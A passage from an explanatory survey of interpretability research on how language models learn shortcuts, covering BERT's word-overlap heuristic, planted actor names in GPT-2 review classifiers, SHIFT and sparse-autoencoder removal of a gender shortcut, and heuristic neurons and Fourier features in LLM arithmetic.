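Removing any single head had little effect on MNLI accuracy. On HANS, removing head 4.0 lowered accuracy on swapped sentences by 41 points, while removing a head outside the core lowered it by half a point on average. Without heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0, BERT answered "entailment" for 96% of the swapped sentences and still scored 80.4% on MNLI. Removing these three heads, which were thought to be part of the shortcut, therefore left BERT relying on the shortcut almost entirely.

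Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads outside the core use what the core heads compute. This is plausible, because a model can hardly detect that the doctor and the president have swapped places unless it first matches the two mentions of each person. Matching words is then a step in the intended computation as well as the basis of the shortcut.

The evidence for this dependence is good but indirect, because the researchers did not trace a signal from the core heads to the others. They say that removing three heads together has a larger effect than the sum of removing each one separately. This is true for swapped sentences (83.1 points against 75.8) but not for the two templates with clauses. A few core heads also fit the simpler explanation. Removing head 10.10 raised accuracy on "if" clauses by 8 points and lowered accuracy on MNLI by 2 points.

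RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, gave similar results with smaller effects. Results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that reads from left to right, were less consistent. On "if" clauses, its smaller subnetworks did better on average than its larger ones. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 had also learned shortcuts towards "contradiction". They warn against applying their results to much larger models.

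### Actors' names in film reviews

Some shortcuts are easier to remove. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one in a collection of film reviews, much as other researchers had planted hospital tags in X-rays. The intended computation was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They edited the training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 on the edited reviews.

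When the names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "bad" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model got almost every review with a misleading name inserted wrong. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews, and matched the label in only 80% of those, lowered accuracy by 4 points.

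To find the mechanism, Eshuijs and colleagues used *path patching*, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation reaches only the later components the researcher chooses. They compared reviews containing the bad actor with the same reviews containing a random name of the same length and gender, and measured the difference between the logits for "negative" and "positive". A few heads in the last layers, especially head 11.2, had most of the direct effect. They then patched again and found that these *label heads* depended mainly on the first MLP layer. They think that this layer retrieves information about the actor at the position of the name, and that the label heads carry it to the end of the text, where it shifts the answer.

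Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activations at the name can't depend on anything later in the review. The label heads pick up evidence for "negative" that the model finished computing before it processed the reviewer's opinion.

As a check, they ran reviews with a random name and patched in only this circuit's activations from the run with the bad actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the reviews contained the actor's name. The circuit therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect on positive reviews and about two thirds on negative ones.

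### Finding the name, and switching off the heads

The researchers turned this result into an attribution method, *head-based token attribution* (HTA). It selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label and gives each token i the score

HTA(i) = Σₕ Aₕ(i) · LDₕ(i)

where Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h pays to token i from the end of the text, and LDₕ(i) is the logit difference that the head would produce if it read only that token. If a head gives a name 0.6 of its attention and the name is worth 5 points of logit difference, that head adds 3 to the name's score.

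HTA needs one run of the model, while LIME, an older method that hides random words and measures how the output changes, needed at least a thousand. Both separated planted names from random ones well, but HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input, did worse.

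Eshuijs and colleagues did not compare HTA with one of the simplest attribution methods, which scores each word by the length of its gradient. This method had done well on BERT in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, where Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens in film reviews and online comments. In some versions one token gave away the label, and in others it took two tokens together or in a certain order. They confirmed that their models used the tokens, then checked how often each attribution method ranked them highest. For BERT, gradient length did best, finding 87 to 100% of the planted tokens, compared with 59 to 100% for the best version of LIME and 47 to 99% for the best version of integrated gradients. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, it often found only about half. Gradient length may not work on GPT-2, but HTA has been shown to have an advantage only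 over the two methods Eshuijs and colleagues tested.

Bastings and colleagues also point out that highlighting words is suited to finding shortcuts that consist of words. Lexical overlap is a relation between two sentences, so a map that highlights "doctor" and "president" in both wouldn't show whether the model had only matched the words or had also compared their order.

Eshuijs and colleagues then ablated the label heads. The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point. Most of the remaining loss came from negative reviews that contained the good actor's name.

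Ablation may have worked better here than in BERT because an actor's name doesn't help a model read the review correctly, whereas matching words helps with the harder NLI pairs. The planted shortcut was also unusually concentrated. In models trained with fewer planted names, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer clearly distinguished the planted name from a random one.

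### Adding counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues built 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI, added them to the training data, and retrained their models. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every group, and its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (84.4% against 84.1%).

A model could achieve this by memorising the templates, so they also trained versions with some templates left out. BERT still scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects when it had seen no such pairs in the added data. Passive sentences were a problem. "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", and the original BERT got all such pairs right, but accuracy fell to 0% when the added data contained only passives that were not entailments. The model had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailment". On a separate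 set of comparative sentences, training on all the added data raised accuracy on the non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

McCoy and colleagues had to suspect the shortcut before they could write counterexamples. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for candidate shortcuts. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs, and the system keeps those that correlate with a label in the training data. It then edits the pattern out of examples without changing their meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction changes. This procedure found the overlap shortcut in BERT without anyone specifying it in advance. Retraining on data balanced by such patterns is a milder intervention than adding HANS templates, and the gain was smaller, at most 12.6 points on HANS.

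A model can keep a shortcut even after retraining improves its answers. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. Laya should follow the descriptions, but when the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version with ordinary training followed the name 59% of the time. Training on examples with misplaced names reduced this to 11%. The researchers then blocked the retrained model's attention to the descriptions in a few middle layers, and it went back to following the name more than half the time. Without the block, the retrained model still read the names, but the descriptions outweighed them.

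## A profession classifier that relied on gender

The repairs to BERT and Laya relied on training examples for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but developers sometimes have no such examples. Marks and colleagues created this situation using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The classifier was meant to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could get every label right from gender alone.

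A common remedy for a spurious feature is to give more weight to the rare examples in which the feature and the label disagree. Training then minimises

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on biography i and wᵢ is its weight. This can't help here. As with the cows and camels, equally confident rules based on profession and on gender have the same loss on every training example, so no choice of weights can favour one of them.

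Marks and colleagues give two reasons to study such an extreme case. First, the examples of each class may come from different sources, as most of the COVID-19 X-rays did. Second, people who train a language model by rating its answers may give the same ratings to good behaviour and to behaviour that merely wins approval.

The profession classifier was a linear classifier trained on activations from Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters. Its input was the residual stream after the fifth layer, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. Training did not change the language model. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

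The classifier gave the right profession for 61.9% of the test biographies, while its answers matched gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women) for 87.4%. Half of the test biographies describe male professors and female nurses, as in the training data. The other half describe female professors and male nurses, so each answer there matches either profession or gender, but not both. The two percentages therefore add up to 50 plus the classifier's accuracy on the first half, which must have been 99.3%. Its accuracy on female professors and male nurses was only about a quarter.

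### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues repaired the classifier with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). After training the classifier, they wrote the language model's activations as sums of sparse autoencoder features. They used a separate autoencoder for the token embeddings and for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Sixteen of these autoencoders cover the part of the model that the classifier uses, and each has 32,768 features, for a total of more than half a million. Each sum also includes the autoencoder's error term, so the model computed exactly what it did before, but the researchers could now change one feature at a time.

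They then estimated how much each feature matters. The *indirect effect* of a feature with activation f on biography x is

IE = m(x, with f set to 0) − m(x)

where m is the classifier's cross-entropy loss. A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. With a pair of inputs, the researcher would patch in f's value from the other input instead of 0.

Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every feature. The gradient gives a cheaper estimate:

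IE ≈ −f · ∂m/∂f

If a feature has an activation of 2 and the loss changes by −0.3 per unit of activation, setting the feature to 0 should raise the loss by about 0.6. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for all the features. But it assumes that the loss changes linearly with the activation, and it was too low for features in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used the average gradient at ten points between the feature's original activation and 0, which is slower but more accurate.

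They summed each feature's effects over the tokens of a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the features whose average effect was above 0.1 or below -0.1. The 67 remaining features formed a *sparse feature circuit*, a circuit made of autoencoder features instead of attention heads or neurons.

Next, a person judged whether each feature was relevant to the task by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose probability changed most when it was ablated. One feature responded to words about women in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). The researchers kept the nurse feature and rejected the one about women, along with 54 others. The texts came from a general collection, so this step needed no new labelled biographies.

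They then set the 55 rejected features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same one-sided data with those features still at zero, so that it could not relearn gender from them. Other researchers have since ablated unwanted concepts while fine-tuning whole chat models.

These are the results on the balanced test set (in %). Chance accuracy for gender is 50%, and the worst group is whichever of the four groups has the lowest profession accuracy.

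| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keyword method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

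With retraining, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of the classifier trained on balanced data and came within 3 points of its accuracy on the worst group. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of balanced labels. The keyword method achieved part of this gain without looking for gender. It trains a classifier only on each biography's similarity to 20 words that the researchers chose in advance, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

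### Why neurons did worse

Marks and colleagues also planned to run SHIFT with neurons, by which they meant single entries of an activation, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence containing capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether such a neuron was related to gender or profession.

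Instead, they used the balanced labels to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy, and replaced their activations with averages. Although the labels gave this method an advantage over SHIFT, which doesn't use them, profession accuracy still reached only 75.5%. Because single neurons tend to mix unrelated information, ablating 55 of them probably left much of the gender information in place and damaged other information.

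The researchers also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how interpretable the most influential units were. Features for the profession task averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

### Recognising the unwanted features

SHIFT ranks features by their effect on the classifier, not by their connection to gender, so a person doesn't have to name the shortcut beforehand but does have to recognise it among the ranked features. Marks and colleagues planted the gender shortcut themselves, and gender is easy to spot in a list of pronouns and names. Their result doesn't show that someone who wasn't expecting a gender shortcut would reject the same features, or that anyone would recognise a less familiar shortcut.

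Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to do the judging. They compared its ratings with their own using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Even after they revised the instructions, kappa was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model tended to miss connections.

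### What the autoencoder leaves out

A person can only reject features that the autoencoder has learned. Any information about gender in the error term stays in the model. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested how much this matters by keeping only the first 4,096 of each autoencoder's 32,768 features. With these smaller dictionaries, SHIFT left gender accuracy at 68.2% and worst-group accuracy at 48.6%. Retraining didn't make up for the missing features. It raised worst-group accuracy to only 57.1% and didn't lower gender accuracy.

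They also made specialised autoencoders by retrieving 8 million tokens of text similar to five biographies and training the full-sized autoencoders further on it. Without retraining, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with the specialised autoencoders and 76.0% with the general ones. With retraining, the difference shrank to half a point (89.5% against 89.0%).

The larger gain may be partly due to how Muhamed and colleagues chose the features. They say they used balanced labels instead of human judgement, and ablated the number of features that worked best on a separate set of biographies. Yet their results for the general autoencoders are identical, on all three measures, to those Marks and colleagues got using human judgement. If Muhamed and colleagues took those figures from the earlier work, they did not compare the two kinds of autoencoder under the same conditions.

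### Features that mix gender and profession

Ablation works best when a feature carries only unwanted information. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had already encountered this problem with an earlier method, *FIND*. They trained small convolutional text classifiers with 30 features each and made a word cloud for each feature from the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers then voted on which class the phrases suggested, with instructions not to treat gender words as evidence. If the vote did not match how the classifier used the feature, the researchers disabled the feature and retrained the last layer.

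For the classifier of surgeons' and nurses' biographies, the workers disabled about 11 of the 30 features. A measure of the disparity in false positives between men and women dropped from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives dropped from 0.338 to 0.149. But the workers kept features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", because these were clearly about surgery. When one annotator instead disabled every feature with prominent gender words, bias fell further, and the F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was only slightly lower than the original classifier's (0.933 versus 0.950).

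The same procedure made bias worse in a detector of abusive language, whose training data had made it prone to flag harmless texts about women. Disabling 12 features based on the workers' votes increased bias on test data from the same collection as the training data and on a second collection. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned women. Plausibly, the retrained last layer relied more on these features once others were gone, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not test this explanation. Disabling every feature with gender words, 18 of the 30, reduced bias on all but one of the measures. It also lowered F1 by 4 points on the first collection and 1 point on the second.

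Sparse autoencoders should reduce this problem, since their training favours features with narrow meanings, but they don't remove it. Before retraining, SHIFT's profession accuracy was 88.5%, 4.5 points below that of the classifier trained on balanced data, although its gender accuracy was already close to chance. Some of the rejected features may have helped identify the profession. The old classifier's weights may also have been poorly suited to the remaining features, which retraining can fix.

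### A score for autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders, the *spurious correlation removal score*:

S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

The three A's are the accuracies on the intended label of the classifier after ablation, the classifier before ablation, and a classifier trained on balanced data. The original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. To avoid human judging, researchers can train a probe for gender and ablate the features that contribute most to it. This makes the test fast, but it requires gender labels, so it no longer shows whether anyone could find an unknown shortcut.

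In the researchers' version of the professor and nurse task on Pythia-70M, a single newer autoencoder raised accuracy from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% for the original set of sixteen. Classifiers trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, relied mainly on profession, even though gender predicted the labels just as well. The researchers therefore ablated profession features and measured how well the classifier then predicted gender. This still tests whether an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but not whether it can repair a model that has learned the wrong one. Training settings also mattered, and with large batches the classifier hardly used gender at all.

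*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made the score one of eight tests and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders. It argues that setting features to zero is a stricter test than pushing a few features to extreme values. A push can change the model's behaviour even when most of the concept is represented elsewhere, but zeroing removes the concept only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, did best on this score although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than others. A smaller error term therefore does not always make an autoencoder better for removing a shortcut.

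Scores can also be very low. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight autoencoders, training each on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. With 20 features ablated, the combination scored 0.066 on professors and nurses, which means it closed less than 7% of the gap. This was still the best of the methods they compared, and one large autoencoder with the same total number of features scored 0.047. They worked at one layer of Pythia-70M with autoencoders trained on 100 million tokens, whereas Marks and colleagues had ablated 55 features across many layers, with autoencoders trained on about 2 billion tokens. SHIFT's success therefore depends heavily on the dictionaries and on how many features one removes.

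### CircuitLasso

Estimating indirect effects takes longer as models grow, because every estimate needs gradients from the whole model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace this step with a regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the autoencoder features z₁, z₂, … at one layer, averages them over each biography, and chooses coefficients a₁, a₂, … to minimise

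prediction loss(y, a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …) + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

where y is the profession. The second term pushes most coefficients towards zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest coefficients, picks out those related to gender and sets them to zero.

CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, while SHIFT took 257.6. On the much larger Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107.4 seconds and SHIFT took 908.4. These times exclude the human judging. CircuitLasso saved about 13 minutes on Gemma-2-9B, which is probably less time than a careful person needs to interpret the 59 features it selected.

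On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso reached a profession accuracy of 90.5% without retraining and 94.2% with it, slightly above SHIFT. The results on the larger models were as follows (profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in %):

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
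| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Keyword method | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

The classifier on Gemma-2-2B needed retraining after SHIFT, which had been optional on Pythia-70M. SHIFT reduced gender accuracy to 51.6%, but the classifier still got more than a quarter of the professions wrong. Retraining on the same one-sided biographies raised profession accuracy to 94.2%, so the activations must still have contained information about profession that the original classifier used poorly. The keyword method came much closer to the other methods than it had on Pythia-70M, and on Gemma-2-9B it matched the best worst-group accuracy.

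SHIFT intervenes on the developer's existing classifier and measures what it uses, whereas CircuitLasso trains a new linear classifier on the autoencoder features and removes gender from that one. The coefficients describe the new classifier exactly, but they are only indirect evidence about the old one, which may have relied on other features or on the error term. Yin and colleagues also warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects inside the language model. Replacing the old classifier may be enough for a developer who only needs a fair profession classifier.

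## Addition and subtraction in language models

Neurons involved in arithmetic are often easier to interpret than the ones Marks and colleagues tried to interpret. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found many neurons that follow a rule that fits in a few words. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180.

For a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", the intended computation is a subtraction procedure that works for any two numbers, like the column method taught in school. A model could instead memorise the answers in its training data. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models they studied do neither and instead use a bag of heuristics. They examined Meta's open models Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The results below are for Llama3-8B unless another model is named.

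### The circuit for "226 − 68 ="

These models read every whole number up to some limit as a single token, so the prompt has four tokens. The researchers used numbers from 0 to 300 and, to find the circuit, only prompts that the model answered correctly. While the model ran on "226 − 68 =", they patched in the output of one attention head or MLP layer from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured the effect on the two answers, 158 and 38:

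E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is the probability before patching and P\* is the probability after. E is large when patching makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

The first MLP layer adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons, for instance, responds to numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy 226, the minus sign and 68 to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. A probe confirmed this order, since it could read the answer accurately only at the last position from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

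The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. Keeping every MLP layer whole and leaving out only attention heads made a high score easier to reach. The circuit needed six heads for addition, subtraction and division, and twenty for multiplication. The researchers also measured performance by dividing the logit of the right answer by the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even when it ranks the right answer a close second.

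The more informative step was to cut down the MLP layers. The output of such a layer is a sum

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

in which hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and ranked them by effect. Keeping the top 200 in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, preserved high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, and the sets for different operations overlapped only in part.

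### How the rules add up to 158

The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers to find out what it responds to. They then applied the logit lens to its vᵢ to see which answers it makes more likely. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another neuron responds when the two numbers are equal and promotes 0. A third promotes multiples of 8.

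None of these rules gives the answer to "226 − 68 =", but a few of them together can. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the logit of every number that fits their rule (real neurons add different amounts):

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
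| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even or the second is below 100. These neurons often don't promote plausible answers themselves, and Nikankin and colleagues think they supply information to later layers. If one neuron responds because 226 is even and another because 68 is even, a later neuron can promote even results. Similarly, the rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to place the result between 150 and 180.

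### Removing the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of patterns by looking at the plots, then matched neurons to patterns automatically. If k prompts fit a pattern, they took the k prompts on which the neuron contributed most, and counted the neuron as a match if at least 60% of those prompts fit the pattern. By this test, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one pattern. That figure may be high partly because the list was long, with many ranges, remainders and digit patterns.

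They then set the activations of all neurons of one type to zero, one type at a time. On prompts that fitted the type's pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on prompts that did not fit. The researchers suggest that accuracy did not collapse because some neurons fail to respond to prompts that fit their rule, and because other rules also help the model answer every prompt.

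In a second experiment, the researchers removed neurons whose patterns matched each prompt's numbers and correct answer. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that did not match. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

That was true at every stage of training they examined, from 23,000 steps, when Pythia first did arithmetic reasonably well, to the end at 143,000. The neurons of the finished model acquired their rules gradually. At each earlier stage, those that would remain at the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all heuristic neurons. There was no sign that Pythia had first learned another method and then dropped it. However, the finished Pythia got only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right, and the removal tests used only correct answers.

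The removal experiments show that the model needs these neurons, and that the patterns predict which neurons matter for which prompt. Nikankin and colleagues say the removals also make another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely", but the experiments don't quite support that. The neurons could also be parts of a single procedure, which would stop working without them.

Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. To explain the errors, the researchers compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, although the researchers had first suspected they had too few. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower when the model was wrong. The rules therefore seem to fail by adding too little to that logit, but such a small difference leaves much of the error unexplained.

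### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that its parts had more clearly separated roles. They used *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, the tool that Chen and colleagues used on vision transformers. The method produces a graph of how features affect one another on a single prompt. Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers have to check it by intervening on the original.

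In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Any ten whole numbers in a row include only one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The 9 in the tens place comes from the estimate, and no step corresponds to carrying a 1.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain arithmetic from what people have written about it, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. A model's account of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

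### Waves and dials

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar split between size and final digits. The researchers trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. Using the logit lens, they saw it approach the answer in stages. Between layers 20 and 30, its prediction was seldom exactly right but often within 10.

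For "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, one MLP layer raised the logits of all even numbers and another raised all numbers ending in 8. Such regular patterns are easy to describe as waves. In an idealised form, the logit of a candidate n is

logit(n) = Σ A_T cos(2π(n − 108) / T)

where T is the length of a wave and A_T its strength. The wave with T = 2 favours even numbers, the one with T = 5 favours 103, 108 and 113, and the one with T = 10 favours 98, 108 and 118. All three are equally high at 98 and at 108. A wave with T = 520 can separate these two, though only weakly, since it falls from 1 at 108 to 0.993 at 98. The long waves therefore need to be strong, but they don't need to peak exactly at 108, because the short ones settle the fine detail. In the real model, the five strongest waves were enough to pick out 108.

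Zhou and colleagues then removed the long waves from the attention layers or the short waves from the MLP layers, and accuracy did not suffer. They concluded that the MLPs mainly estimate size and attention mainly handles remainders. This conclusion conflicts with the results for Llama3-8B, where the important heads only copied single tokens. The discrepancy may come from the extra training on sums or from differences between the models.

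The model seems to learn the short waves from ordinary text. A copy of GPT-2-XL trained on sums from scratch used only long waves and was less accurate. When the researchers gave it token embeddings from a model already trained on text, it reached perfect accuracy on the test set.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models combine these waves by rotation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Imagine a dial with ten positions. The number 36 points to 6, and turning the dial by another 59 steps brings it to 5, the last digit of 95. A model with dials of 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions could add by turning all of them. In their account, each number a is stored as

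helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

with a sine and a cosine for each dial, a itself for overall size, and a fitted matrix C. This is a helix because the number moves forward as it goes round.

The researchers tested this by giving GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activation with the right number's. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34. Inserting the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09, so the helix's periodic components matter.

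In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The obvious way to build it is with identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this step in the model. They know what goes in and what comes out, and infer the rotation between them.

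### Rules or a procedure?

These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron's input may rise and fall with a + b in a wave that repeats every 10. The MLP's nonlinear function cuts off the low part of the wave, so the neuron is active only for sums with certain last digits. Nikankin and colleagues would call this neuron a last-digit heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a neuron that takes the helix as input. A neuron with a longer wave would be active over a range of sums. The estimate and last-digit paths in Claude likewise resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL.

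Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons jointly carry out one procedure. The best evidence that they do is that a helix for a + b with only nine terms described GPT-J's activations at the last position very well. At some layers, the helix did better in patching tests than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. A loose collection of rules would not obviously produce such a compact structure.

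But the procedure leaves much unexplained. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with fitted waves, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs. The helix of the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at addition (98.0% correct, against 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia). The neuron that promotes multiples of 8 doesn't match any of the four dials, although it comes from subtraction, which they studied less. They accept that the models may use other methods besides rotation.

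The two groups also measured different accuracy in the same models. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right with numbers below 100 and some instructions in the prompt, but only 23% in the test by Nikankin and colleagues, which used bare prompts and numbers up to 300. On current evidence, waves describe what many of the neurons respond to, and the list of heuristics describes these neurons one at a time, along with some that the waves miss. Nobody has yet observed the step that would turn them into a single algorithm.

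Newer models may add and subtract differently. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images. They used a trained search to find 22 directions in its activations that control the answer to an addition or subtraction. The 11 most wave-like directions recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

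Unlike the models above, Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so Juan and colleagues could test when it has the whole answer. They took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the part of the activation that does not affect the digit being written. The model still wrote the first digit, then wrote the other number's second digit in 77.6% of cases. It had apparently worked out the complete answer before it began to write.

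### The same sum in words and in code

All the prompts so far were bare sums or close to it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) posed the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems to three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It ranked the neurons separately for each form and found that the overlap between forms was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. With all but the shared neurons ablated in the later MLP layers, the models kept almost all of their performance on addition and subtraction.

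They also looked for calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying those of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The repair supports this only in part, because the successful run had already computed the answer and copying its activations may have carried that answer over. The repair shows that the model can use the neurons' output in either form of the problem, but the original fault could lie earlier, for example in how the model picks the numbers out of a word problem.

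The results also make the neurons' labels seem less reliable. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of pattern types in all three forms (53.9% for addition and 23.5% for subtraction). Partial agreement was much higher, and well above chance. A neuron labeled a range detector based on bare sums may thus fit a somewhat different description in a word problem.

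### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Comparing measurements is a form of subtraction, and here the heuristics are easier to tell apart from the intended rule. A model should put both quantities on one scale and compare them. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, express this as a margin:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

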